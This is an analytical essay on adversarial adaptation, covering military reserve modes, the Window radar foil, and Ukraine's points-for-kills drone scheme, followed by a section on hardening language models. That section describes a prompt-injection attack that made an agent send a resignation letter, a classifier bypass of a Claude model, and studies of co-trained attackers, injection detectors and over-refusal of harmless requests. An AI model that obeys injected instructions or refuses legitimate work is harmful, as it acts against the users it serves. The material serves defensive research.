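US doctrine calls such methods wartime reserve modes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012) defines them as characteristics and operating procedures of equipment such as sensors, radios and weapons that will help in war if enemy commanders don't know or understand them beforehand. An enemy who did know about them could exploit or neutralise them, so forces save them for wartime or emergencies and seldom use them before then. The US military replaced this publication with a broader one in May 2020, according to Army Times' *Changes to electronic warfare document impacts all US service branches* (2020),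 but kept the concept.

In the model of coverage, a reserve mode is a fix with almost no delay, because the army prepared it earlier. An army with three such modes, each good for six weeks, could switch from one to the next for 18 weeks of continuous coverage. After that, it would again have to field new fixes as the old ones failed. But a reserve mode has never faced a live enemy, so the army has to rely on its own tests, as it did with the Excalibur.

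The best time to use a reserve mode depends on how much it would help now and later. Suppose it would prevent 10 losses a week in a quiet period and 50 a week during a major offensive, and would work for six weeks after its first use. Using it now would prevent 60 losses. Saving it for the offensive would prevent 300 if it still worked then, so saving it is better if the chance of that is more than 20 percent. The chance falls over time, since the enemy may discover the method independently or change equipment for unrelated reasons.

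Individual units may not want to hold a method back. Ukraine's drone units, for example, earn rewards for confirmed hits under a points system, so a unit gains nothing from a method it saves for someone else's offensive.

### Window

The most famous case of such a delay comes from the Second World War. Window was the British code name for strips of metal foil that aircraft dropped to confuse radar. A bundle of strips produced an echo like a bomber's, so a cloud of them could hide the real aircraft.

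British scientists had shown by early 1942 that the strips worked, but commanders held them back for more than a year because they feared that Germany would copy the idea and use it to bomb Britain, whose radars were also vulnerable. German scientists had already made the same discovery. Their leaders kept it secret for the same reason, and Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, restricted the research so severely that he delayed work on countermeasures.

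British bombers first used Window on the night of 24 July 1943, when the Royal Air Force sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg and lost 12, or 1.5 percent. Losses on major raids in the preceding months had been 4 to 5 percent. At 4.5 percent, the Royal Air Force would have lost about 24 more bombers. One night is too little evidence to establish how much of the difference was due to Window, but German radar operators were plainly unable to follow the bombers as before. The loss rate measures only aircraft losses. The series of raids on Hamburg that began that night killed tens of thousands of people, most of them civilians.

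Germany adapted quickly. Controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to a single bomber and instead sent fighters to join the bomber stream. By early 1944 many of the fighters carried a new radar that the existing strips did not affect. On 30 March 1944 the Royal Air Force lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, or 12 percent. Moonlight and the choice of route contributed to those losses, so they were not due to the new radar alone. But British losses had clearly risen since the first night over Hamburg.

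The British were also right to fear imitation. German bombers began dropping their own foil over England in October 1943, but by then Germany had far fewer bombers to send than Britain did. The delay had given British engineers time to work on radars that could cope with foil, but it had also left British crews without protection on hundreds of nights. People who favoured earlier use had good reason to think this harm outweighed the benefits of waiting.

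### What an opponent chooses to reveal

If opponents save some methods for later, field records cover only the methods they have chosen to use. Suppose a defence stops 95 percent of the enemy's usual attacks but would stop only 20 percent of those it holds in reserve. The recorded rate will stay at 95 percent for as long as the enemy waits. If half the attacks on the first day of an offensive use reserve methods, the defence will stop 57.5 percent of that day's attacks.

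Collecting more data before the offensive would only make the operator more certain of the 95 percent. The weighting that payment companies use can't help either, because reserve attacks have no chance of entering the record until the enemy reveals them.

Selection can make the weakness worse. Suppose one version of the defence would stop 60 percent of the reserve attacks and another only 20 percent, while both stop 95 percent of the usual ones. Their field records would look the same, so the second version will spread if it is slightly cheaper or easier to update.

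Each side tries to find out what the other is hiding. The 2012 doctrine describes electronic probing, in which a force transmits signals into an enemy's equipment to learn what it does. Spammers similarly send test messages to learn how a filter works. The owner can limit what probing reveals by having the equipment respond only in its ordinary mode.

A pilot's own actions also affect what they learn about enemy jamming. The trainer from Typhoon told Gosselin-Malo that Russian jammers can't run day and night, because power and people are in short supply. Operators tend to look at who is flying before they switch the jammers on. A pilot who hits the target at once may therefore never see what the jammer would have done, and so learn little about the defences.

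Jamming an enemy's radio can also cut off a source of intelligence. Intelligence officers can listen while the enemy is talking, so US doctrine protects some enemy frequencies from jamming until a commander has weighed the benefit against the loss of intelligence. A payment company makes a similar choice when it releases some of its blocked payments, accepting fraud in return for evidence.

The enemy may also send false signals for an army to record. The 2012 doctrine includes simulating capabilities, even nonexistent ones, to mislead. An army that responded to such a signal could spend weeks countering a capability that doesn't exist, or weaken its defence against a real threat. American analysts therefore check whether a new signal reflects a real change in the enemy's equipment, a malfunction or an error in their own recording. An army in a hurry to update has less time for this check.

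A record with no hostile attacks is even harder to interpret. During the 2024 Olympics, French forces detected 397 unauthorised drones, jammed 91 of them and recorded no malicious incidents. The defences may have deterred attackers, or nobody may have planned an attack. The jamming worked on drones flown by people who had broken the rules, most of whom had probably done nothing to prepare for it.

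Captured equipment can reveal what an opponent did not mean to show. In July 1944 a German night fighter carrying a new radar landed at an English airfield by mistake. British scientists examined the radar and soon had foil that worked against it. An army can also ask its own experts to invent attacks that the enemy has not yet used, although these may differ from the ones the enemy later uses.

Armies fighting for survival have less reason to hold anything back, so a long and intense war probably reveals more than minor clashes do. Other countries learn from it too. A senior Ukrainian officer told The Washington Post that Russia was certainly sharing what it learned with China, and that China was watching the war in any case. Western armies that train their systems on shared battlefield data from Ukraine will learn a lot about Russian jamming, but very little about methods China has never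 used there.

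## Explicit scoring: Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus, also called ePoints, is a rare example of explicit scoring in a live contest. Drone units send the government videos of their hits, earn a set number of points for each kind of target, and spend the points on equipment. Most operators never write down exactly what they reward. Their filters or weapons spread through many separate decisions by engineers, buyers and soldiers, and an outsider can only infer from the results what those decisions favoured.

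### From a hit to the next design

To claim points, a unit normally needs two videos, one from the attack drone as it approaches the target and one from a second drone that films the result, according to Shevko (2025) in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*. The unit uploads both to Delta, the army's system for sharing battlefield information. Analysts in Kyiv then check each video and decide whether the drone destroyed the target or only hit it, which earns fewer points, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

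The unit then chooses equipment on Brave1 Market, a government website. It orders directly from the manufacturer, and the state handles payment and delivery, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. In 2025 delivery could be very slow. Captain Oksana Rubanyak, a drone company commander, told Shevko that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned. By summer 2026, delivery of in-stock items took seven days on average.

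The results also reach the people who design the drones. In January 2026 the ministry announced a dashboard that shows manufacturers how their products perform in battle (*Mykhailo Fedorov: 240,000 drones ordered*). The ministry also uses the data to set requirements for the equipment it buys centrally. Scott Boston of RAND, an American research organisation, called soldiers' orders a "marketplace signal" of what they want and what they don't, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026).

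Units with the most points have the most weight in this signal, so a drone that suits a high-scoring unit will attract more orders than one that suits a unit guarding a quiet stretch of the front. The video rule may also influence design. Suppose model A destroys its target on 50 percent of flights but keeps its picture until impact on only 60 percent of those. Model B destroys its target on 40 percent of flights and keeps its picture on 90 percent of those. If the second drone's video is always available, model A earns points on 30 flights in 100 and model B on 36. A unit that buys to maximize its points will choose model B, although it destroys fewer targets.

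The scheme began as a pilot in August 2024, and the version tied to Brave1 Market started on 1 August 2025. In its first year, more than 400 units used points to order $1 billion worth of equipment and received about 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare systems, according to the ministry's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders*. That is equivalent to about a ninth of the 4.5 million drones Ukraine made in 2025. Monthly orders reached a record of more than UAH 5 billion in June 2026.

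Some published figures are larger, but they probably cover more than the points scheme. Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most*, put orders at over $2 billion. On the same day, the government's newspaper, Урядовий кур’єр, in *Що потрібно бойовим підрозділам* (2026), reported roughly the same sum, over UAH 100 billion, for everything that units had received through DOT-Chain Defence, the state ordering system behind Brave1 Market. That system also supplies equipment that units get without using points.

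### New values for a changing enemy

When the scheme began, killing an infantryman earned 2 or 3 points, depending on the account, while a tank earned far more. Shevko reports that some drone teams chased armoured vehicles and ignored infantry who were getting dangerously close. After arguments between drone commanders and the General Staff, the score for killing an infantryman rose to 6 points.

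Russian forces were changing tactics too. They pulled vehicles back from the front because drones destroyed them so quickly, and relied more on small groups of infantry. In The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency that runs Brave1, gives this as the reason for the next revision of the points. Ukraine doubled the points for an infantryman in autumn 2025, and by spring 2026 an enemy drone pilot was worth twice as many points as an infantryman.

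The current point values are secret, and published ones differ from month to month. The figures come from Shevko, the BBC, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone units competition awards e-points for the most kills*, DroneXL (2025) and The Telegraph's report, reposted as *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* (2026).

| Source | Date | Infantryman killed | Drone operator killed | Tank destroyed |
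|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevko | June 2025 | 12 | 3.2 | 40 |
| BBC | July 2025 | 6 | not given | 40 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | August 2025 | not given | 25 | 8 |
| DroneXL | November 2025 | 12 | 25 | 40 |
| The Telegraph | January 2026 | 12 | 25 | 40 |

Some of these differences must reflect real revisions, such as the rise in points for drone operators. Others look like errors or different ways of counting, since it is unlikely that a tank's value fell from 40 points to 8 and then returned to 40 within three months. Linking a change in behaviour to a change in points requires the exact date of the revision, and press reports give different dates for when infantry reached 12 points.

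Whatever the government's reason for keeping the point values secret, doing so has a military advantage, because an enemy who knew them could set out cheap decoys of the highest-scoring targets. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the scheme now rewards.

Even with exact dates, it would be hard to separate the effect of the points from the effect of Russia moving its vehicles back. Suppose a crew finds one vehicle every four hours and one infantryman every hour, and gets a confirmed kill half the time. At 40 points per vehicle and 2 per infantryman, it earns 5 points an hour from vehicles and 1 from infantry. If Russia then moves its vehicles back so that the crew finds only one every 20 hours, vehicles also earn it 1 point an hour. Raising infantry to 6 points would earn it 3 an hour from infantry, and raising them to 12 would earn it 6. The crew now has two reasons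 to hunt infantry, because vehicles are harder to find and infantry are worth more, and nobody could tell from the number of infantry it kills how much each reason contributed.

The latest revision, on 4 December 2026, gives air-defence teams five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 attack drone as for an ordinary piston-engine Shahed (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). The aim is to get units to use new weapons that can stop the jets, such as fast interceptor drones and automatic turrets, according to РБК-Україна's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних "Шахедів"*.

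Russia had already been using more of the jets for months. In the summer Brovdi, Ukraine's drone chief, told PBS that their concentration had increased two and a half times within weeks. Changing a points table takes almost no time, yet this change took much longer than the six weeks that armies in Ukraine reportedly need for a countermeasure. The government may have been waiting for the interceptors, because a higher reward can't help units that have no way to reach the target.

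### What earns points and what doesn't

The scheme can reward only what a unit can prove. The table compares some things that earn points with related things that don't.

| Earns points | Earns nothing |
|---|---|
| A hit that two drones film | The same hit when one video is missing |
| An enemy soldier killed or captured | An attack the enemy calls off because drones are overhead |
| A vehicle destroyed on a busy front | A quiet sector that stays quiet |
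| A unit's own reconnaissance mission | A warning passed to the unit next door |

Videos are often missing. The attack drone's picture may cut out just before impact, or the second drone may be busy directing artillery. Rostyslav, a soldier in a drone regiment, told Shevko that his unit flew missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind Russian lines that "don't count" because nobody could film the result.

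Units can also earn points for a video of a strike that achieved nothing. One soldier complained to the BBC that units attacked already disabled vehicles and spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, sees this as a case of Goodhart's law and warns that crews may waste scarce munitions on duplicate kills.

Other side effects don't appear in the videos. Shevko reports that some units kept intelligence from their neighbours and others moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones, leaving positions exposed. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames selfish commanders, who he says are a minority. After his regiment and a National Guard brigade destroyed three vehicles together, each commander insisted that the other take credit for the one vehicle in dispute.

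Even if Fedorenko is right about most commanders, the points favour the selfish ones, because a unit gains equipment by keeping a target to itself and gives it up by sharing. If keeping targets brings in more drones, the units that do it will carry out a growing share of the strikes, even if no commander becomes more selfish.

In November 2025 the government was extending the scheme to reconnaissance, artillery and logistics, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025). Capturing a soldier already earned ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. By January 2026, evacuating wounded comrades with a ground robot earned a unit more points than hitting an infantry position, Al-Majdalani reports.

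These changes reward work that saves lives and that the original scheme ignored. They still depend on a countable event, such as a completed delivery or evacuation. Ground robots carried out 9,000 missions in March 2026, according to The Blaze, an American outlet. Its writer objects that the calculation leaves out exhaustion and the confusion of battle. Repairing equipment and holding a trench for another week are also hard to count as missions.

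### Whether the strong units pull away

Critics also say the scheme rewards units for being well equipped. A unit needs drones to earn points, which it then uses to get more drones. Denys, a drone pilot, compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a club without good players at the start can't catch up.

How far this goes depends on what a drone earns. Suppose a unit receives b drones a month from regular supply, and each drone it uses earns enough points, on average, for r new ones. If it uses x drones this month, next month it has

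b + r × x.

When r is below 1, the number settles at b/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, a unit that gets 100 drones a month from regular supply ends up with 200, and one that gets 50 ends up with 100. The points double the gap between two equally skilled units. If both got 75, they would both end up with 150, whatever they had at the start. An early lead would grow by itself only if r were 1 or more, and only until supplies ran out.

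For most units, r is probably lower than that. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a drone regiment, told Business Insider that killing one Russian soldier earned enough points for a drone, and many drones miss. In 2025 many units got about 20 percent of their drones through the scheme. For such a unit r would be 0.2, and the points would widen a gap in regular supply by only a quarter.

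The most useful remedy is therefore to even out the regular supply. On 30 June 2026 Ukraine announced a guaranteed monthly minimum of drones for each unit, because supplies differed between brigades and units found it hard to plan (Алєксєєв, 2026, *Федоров анонсував новий стандарт забезпечення Сил оборони дронами*). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister and the main promoter of the points scheme, did not blame the points for the differences. The minimum also gives units in quiet sectors some drones before the fighting there picks up, which the points can't do.

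### Whether video keeps strikes lawful

In *Ready Soldier One*, Bird and Lukomski (2025), two US Army lawyers writing in a personal capacity, argue that the scheme can help soldiers obey the law of armed conflict. That law requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians, and Bird and Lukomski point out that a unit earns points only if it supplies visual proof of what it attacked. The videos form a permanent record that investigators can examine, which may deter crimes. The Fourth Geneva Convention requires states to punish grave breaches, and they read this as implying a duty to preserve evidence.

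A recording can also show whether the crew took precautions and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Bird and Lukomski also see a benefit in the official marketplace, because units that buy drones privately may get weapons that nobody has checked for security or reviewed for legality.

They have two main reservations. They did not know whether units had to submit all their footage, and if not, a unit might leave out a questionable attack. A unit in need of equipment might also strike on incomplete intelligence. They reply to the second that drones are scarce, so crews have reason not to waste them. But scarcity also gives crews a reason to strike, because a unit that is short of drones has the greatest need of points.

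The points do little to discourage a doubtful strike. A soldier is worth 12 points, so if a crew is only 50 percent sure that a figure is a soldier, the strike is worth 6 points on average. Published descriptions of the scheme mention no deduction for hitting a civilian. To make a crew hold fire until it was 90 percent sure, the scheme would have to deduct 108 points for a mistake (0.9 × 12 = 0.1 × 108), ignoring the price of the drone. Orders and criminal law give crews much stronger reasons to hold fire than points could, but both the law and a deduction depend on someone seeing the footage.

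The argument for the video rule is therefore strongest for strikes that units submit, which are the least likely to be unlawful. Bird and Lukomski also note that the scheme does not seem to give leaders a mandate to question operational decisions. The analysts in Kyiv check whether a drone hit its target, not whether the crew should have attacked it. Requiring units to keep the footage of every flight, even if they claimed no points for it, would make the legal case much stronger.

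### Whether the points reward what wins the war

By 2026 the scheme's defenders could cite attacks on more ambitious targets. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Business Insider that soldiers used to concentrate on the infantry and tanks in front of them, but that revised rewards had encouraged them to attack barracks, supply sites and trucks more than 100 kilometres from the front. Zhluktenko agreed that the points were "absolutely" changing what soldiers attacked, though he didn't think the scheme was perfect.

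A second defence of the points scheme is that it contributes to attrition. Ukraine aimed to kill or disable at least 50,000 Russian soldiers a month and to kill 200 for every square kilometre Russia took. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) argues that Ukraine's defence sector, including the points scheme, was making these goals attainable. Ukrainian officials said drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April 2026, about 70 percent of the monthly target.

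Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told The Washington Post that Russia couldn't build up reserves with losses at that rate, but that "just killing Russian infantry" would not be enough for Ukraine to win. He thinks that most of the fighting is now between the two sides' drone units, each trying to drive the other back, and that Ukraine also needs better coordination and more strikes deep behind the front.

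His argument is hard to reconcile with a score in which infantry are the easiest source of points. Doubling the reward for drone pilots partly addresses it, but only if pilots take less than twice as long to find and kill. If a crew needs one hour to kill an infantryman worth 12 points and three hours to kill a pilot worth 25, it earns 12 points an hour from infantry and about 8 from pilots. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an army officer and drone pilot, had made a similar complaint in 2025, telling Shevko that crews no longer had an incentive to find the air-defence systems that shot down Ukraine's most expensive drones.

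Commanders can correct a bad point value once they notice it, and have done so several times. Al-Majdalani advises treating each change in the points as a strategic decision and debating it openly, which is difficult when the values are secret.

### Changed conduct or better recording

Fedorov has credited the points with large effects. He said that raising infantry from 2 points to 6 doubled the number of enemies killed within a month, according to Euromaidan Press, summarising an interview with Politico. The figure may be accurate as a count of verified kills and still say little about how soldiers fought, because

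verified hits = attacks × share that hit × share that units film and submit.

Suppose units hit 1,000 infantrymen a month but film only 30 percent of the hits well enough to claim them. If a higher reward leads them to send a second drone more often and film 60 percent, verified hits double from 300 to 600, even though Russia loses no more soldiers than before.

Drone teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, double the figure of the previous October. The Independent's *Ukraine military using video game-style reward system* links the increase to the doubled reward for infantry, but more units may also have been reporting. The Guardian reports that participation grew from 95 units in August to 400, though Shevko had already counted more than 420 in June, so the 95 may refer only to the relaunched scheme. Losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers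 have less natural cover.

Verified strikes rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to the ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). About 193,500 soldiers had been killed or seriously wounded by mid-July, roughly 30,000 a month. In December 2025 the figure was 35,000, out of 106,859 targets (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results*, 2026). Most of the growth in strikes therefore probably came from other kinds of target. Some of it may also have come from new rules, since the scheme had recently begun to reward snipers and teams that shoot down Shaheds, and Fedorov was promising better video verification (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*, 2026).

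Evidence from outside the scheme is more convincing. Meduza, a Russian opposition outlet, analysed strike coordinates collected by the GeoConfirmed project and found that the average depth of strikes increased significantly in May and June 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's long-range strikes against Russia are growing in scale and reach* (2026). This suggests that Ukrainian forces did attack different targets. It doesn't show that the points caused the change, because Ukraine was also running a campaign against Russian logistics at the time, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubles deep strikes beyond 50 km* (2026) calls the "Logistics Lockdown".

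Flight logs could show whether a higher reward for hitting drone pilots changed what crews did or only what they recorded. If it changed what they did, crews would fly more attacks against pilots, including failed ones that earn nothing. If it changed only recording, the number of attacks would stay the same, but a second drone would film more of them. The government could also introduce a new point value in some randomly chosen units a few weeks before the rest. Russian tactics, the weather and commanders' orders would affect both groups, so a difference in their attacks would be good evidence that the points caused it. The units would need to be far enough apart that one group could not take targets from the other.

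Neither comparison would reveal strikes that units chose not to report. To find those, reviewers would have to pick flights at random and watch the complete footage, whether or not the unit had claimed points. They could then estimate how many hits go unreported and how often crews strike the wrong person. Such a review would take analysts' time, and crews might resent it. It would also miss any flight whose video was lost, so the logs would have to show which recordings were missing.

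## Language models refined against attackers

Developers who harden language models need to judge whether each attempted attack succeeded, much as analysts in Kyiv judge whether a drone's hit counts, and they often leave that judgment to a program or another model. They deal with two main kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides hostile instructions in text, such as a web page or an email, that a model will read while working for another person. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model help with something its developer prohibits.

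Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, which can take actions such as sending emails or making payments. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack in which a user asked an agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. An agent has to read untrusted text to do its job, and no simple rule separates the user's instructions from the attacker's because both arrive as ordinary language.

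### Finding attacks and training on them

The agent in that example belongs to OpenAI's Atlas browser, and OpenAI found the attack itself, using a language model it had trained to attack the agent. The training method was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. This attacker tests draft attacks on a simulation of the agent and gets back the agent's actions and its reasoning, which outsiders never see. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, looks for improvements to its other safeguards, and releases the result. One such update had reached all Atlas users by December 2025.

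The main attacker in this loop is one of OpenAI's own models, so the loop is closer to self-play than to adversarial deployment. Real opponents contribute indirectly, because OpenAI watches its services for outsiders' attacks and can imitate them in training. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas users were posting successful attacks on social media within days of the launch, and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. OpenAI says its trained attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. Human attackers may also have strategies that the trained attacker never finds.

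Anthropic refined the safeguards on one of its Claude models after outsiders found a way past them. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller models that block requests or answers resembling help with a cyberattack. According to Quartz (2026), government and independent testers had spent thousands of hours on the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Within three days of the release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way past the classifiers. It imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Access resumed on 1 July.

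The 99 percent figure measures only one technique, so it shows local progress. Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, so the testers may not have missed anything serious. The Amazon team, like other researchers who test a deployed system, is only a borderline case of a live opponent.

### Training attacker and defender together

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other on prompt injection. Both started from the same language model. The defender used software tools to carry out tasks such as shopping and banking, and the attacker could insert text at set points in what the tools returned. The attacker saw how the defender had reacted to earlier insertions in the same task and could change the next one. Both sides trained against current opponents and stored earlier versions of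 them, as in a hall of fame.

Programs checked each finished task to see whether the attack had achieved its aim and whether the defender had done what the user wanted. The defender earned 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it, and −1 if the attack succeeded. This reward discourages needless refusal. If a defender that attempts the task falls for the attack with probability p and otherwise completes the task, it earns 1 − 2p on average, which is more than the −0.2 for giving up as long as p is below 0.6.

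In a further stage, the researchers ran the stored attackers against two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs. The table gives results averaged over three rounds of testing against an attacker that adapts within each task.

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
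|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Co-trained, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Co-trained, current and stored opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| The same, then trained to imitate stronger models | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

After co-training alone, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, and the stored opponents accounted for only about two points of the improvement. Most of the remaining improvement came when imitation was added, but co-training also made imitation more effective. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of demonstrations, 15.0 percent of attacks succeeded against the original model after it imitated responses to fixed attacks. Collecting the demonstrations with co-trained attackers cut this to 6.0 percent, starting from the co-trained defender cut it to 9.0 percent,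 and doing both cut it to 0.25 percent.

These very low figures come from one fixed attacker that had one run at each task and remembered nothing from earlier tasks. When four stored attackers had two runs each, at least one succeeded in 5.0 percent of cases.

An unfamiliar attacker succeeded even more often. On AgentLAB, a separate set of tests in which GPT-5.4 writes the attacks, the success rate was 37.4 percent against the original model, 15.8 percent against the co-trained defender and 14.1 percent against the final one. Imitation barely helped here, although it had almost eliminated successful attacks by the familiar opponent. This is consistent with over-specialisation, but the tasks were also different. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers built on other models could expose weaknesses that their own attackers miss.

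The last stage did harm in one area, travel tasks with a standard set of attacks. It lowered the share of tasks completed safely by 15 percentage points, while the share of successful attacks stayed at 2.9 percent.

### Attack success against usefulness

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and filter what it reads. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector that deletes hostile sentences from a text before the agent receives it. An instruction to send an invoice to a certain address may be an attack or exactly what the user wanted, so the detector has to take account of context. It represents each sentence s by two lists of numbers. One is φ(s), which encodes the sentence alone. The other is

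φ(request + full text) − φ(request + text without s),

which encodes what the sentence adds. A small neural network turns both into a probability that the sentence is hostile, and the detector deletes any sentence above a threshold.

To prepare the detector for opponents who reword their attacks, Liu and colleagues continued its training with hostile instructions that a language model had rewritten. They minimised

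α × (loss on rewritten attacks) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples),

so α is the weight on adversarial training. They then tested it against a separate attacker that revised each attack over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are two collections of agent tasks, and AgentDyn's are more complex.

| Weight on adversarial training (α) | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
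|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.5% | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

On AgentDojo, a small amount of adversarial training reduced successful attacks with almost no harm to ordinary tasks. A weight of 5 percent stopped every attack but also prevented many ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, a weight of 10 percent left the agent unable to complete any task, though this setting still ranks as the best detector in the table if only successful attacks are counted.

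The right weight depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose attackers target one task in 1,000. A weight of 5 percent is then better than 0.5 percent, on the AgentDojo figures, only if a successful attack does more than about 2,300 times as much harm as a failed task. That may be true for an agent with access to a bank account, but is unlikely for one that sorts newsletters. The trade-off also varies by type of work. Adversarial training made successful attacks much rarer in banking tasks with little loss of performance, but in tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, it reduced performance a lot and successful attacks only slightly.

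Moving the threshold gave less control. On AgentDojo, thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all let through between 7 and 8 percent of attacks. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 18, 37 and 23 percent of its tasks at these settings. A looser threshold deletes fewer sentences, so it should not have made the agent less useful. There were only 60 attack-free tasks, so chance probably explains much of the drop from 37 to 23 percent.

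Liu and colleagues also tested filters by other developers. One of them, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but let through 26.7 percent once the attacker could revise its wording.

### Attackers that lose their variety

Trained attackers tend to repeat themselves, which limits what a defender can learn from them. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the cause in a study of jailbreaks. In each of 24 rounds, an attacker model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a defender model answered them, and a judge model marked each attack as a success or a failure. An attack's score was

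A = (r − r̄)/σ,

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of r among the 16 attacks on the same request. If four of the 16 succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the attacker write more attacks like the successes. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them, a small case of disengagement. Nothing in the score rewards an attack for being different.

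Tava measured variety as the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same request, divided by that average for the untrained attacker, so a value of 1 means no variety was lost. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the original defender.

| Condition | Variety after 12 rounds | Variety after 24 rounds | Success after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
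| Attacker and defender both train | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Only the attacker trains | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Both train, attacker at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

Attacks became less varied in all three conditions, so the loss of variety does not require an adapting defender, which at most delays it. The score is the more likely cause, because successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in general did from the first round, and training favoured them. By the last rounds of the first condition, more than 80 percent of the training attacks began with the same few words.

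Tava ran each condition only once, so the differences between them are uncertain. The first two conditions were identical until the defender's first update, yet their variety already differed by 0.16 at that point. Three earlier co-trained runs had values of 0.70 to 0.76 after 12 rounds, so the 0.891 may be unusually high and the delay shorter than it looks. The decline itself is much better supported, because those runs also ended well below 1, at 0.60 to 0.64, although part of the decline reflects longer attacks rather than fewer ideas.

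### Recognising harm or recognising attacks

These loops reward a defender for resisting the families of attack it has met, and an attacker for whatever the judge counts as success. Zhang and colleagues' programs could check what an agent had done. Judging whether a written answer is harmful is more subjective, and Tava relied on a single classifier with no human check. Suppose one kind of attack obtains real help 20 percent of the time and another only 10 percent, but the judge also mistakes 15 percent of the harmless answers to the weaker attack for harmful ones. The weaker attack then scores 23.5 percent and spreads, and more than half of its successes that the defender trains against are the judge's errors.

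A defender can also do well on its training data and still fail against new attacks. In the late updates of Tava's co-trained run, the defender favoured the safe response more strongly than the original model did in every training pair that Tava checked, yet 57 to 65 percent of the attacker's new attacks succeeded. The updates were short, and longer ones might have worked better. But the same pattern would appear if the defender had learned the form of particular attacks rather than the harm they aimed at.

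In the detector study, Liu and colleagues similarly found that successful attacks on AgentDyn fell from 8.6 to 4.9 percent when they hid the surrounding text from the detector. But the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 36.7 to 16.7 percent, because the detector was deleting too many harmless sentences.

A developer could test whether a model recognises harm or only the form of known attacks by giving it harmless requests that look like known attacks and harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. A model that recognises only the form would refuse the harmless requests and answer the harmful ones.

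### Refusals of harmless requests

A language model's false alarms are wrongful refusals, and Anthropic deliberately accepts some of them. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they also block requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very safe to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model, and the classifier that Anthropic added in June flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. Anthropic reports how often the new classifier catches the Amazon technique, but not how often it flags harmless requests.

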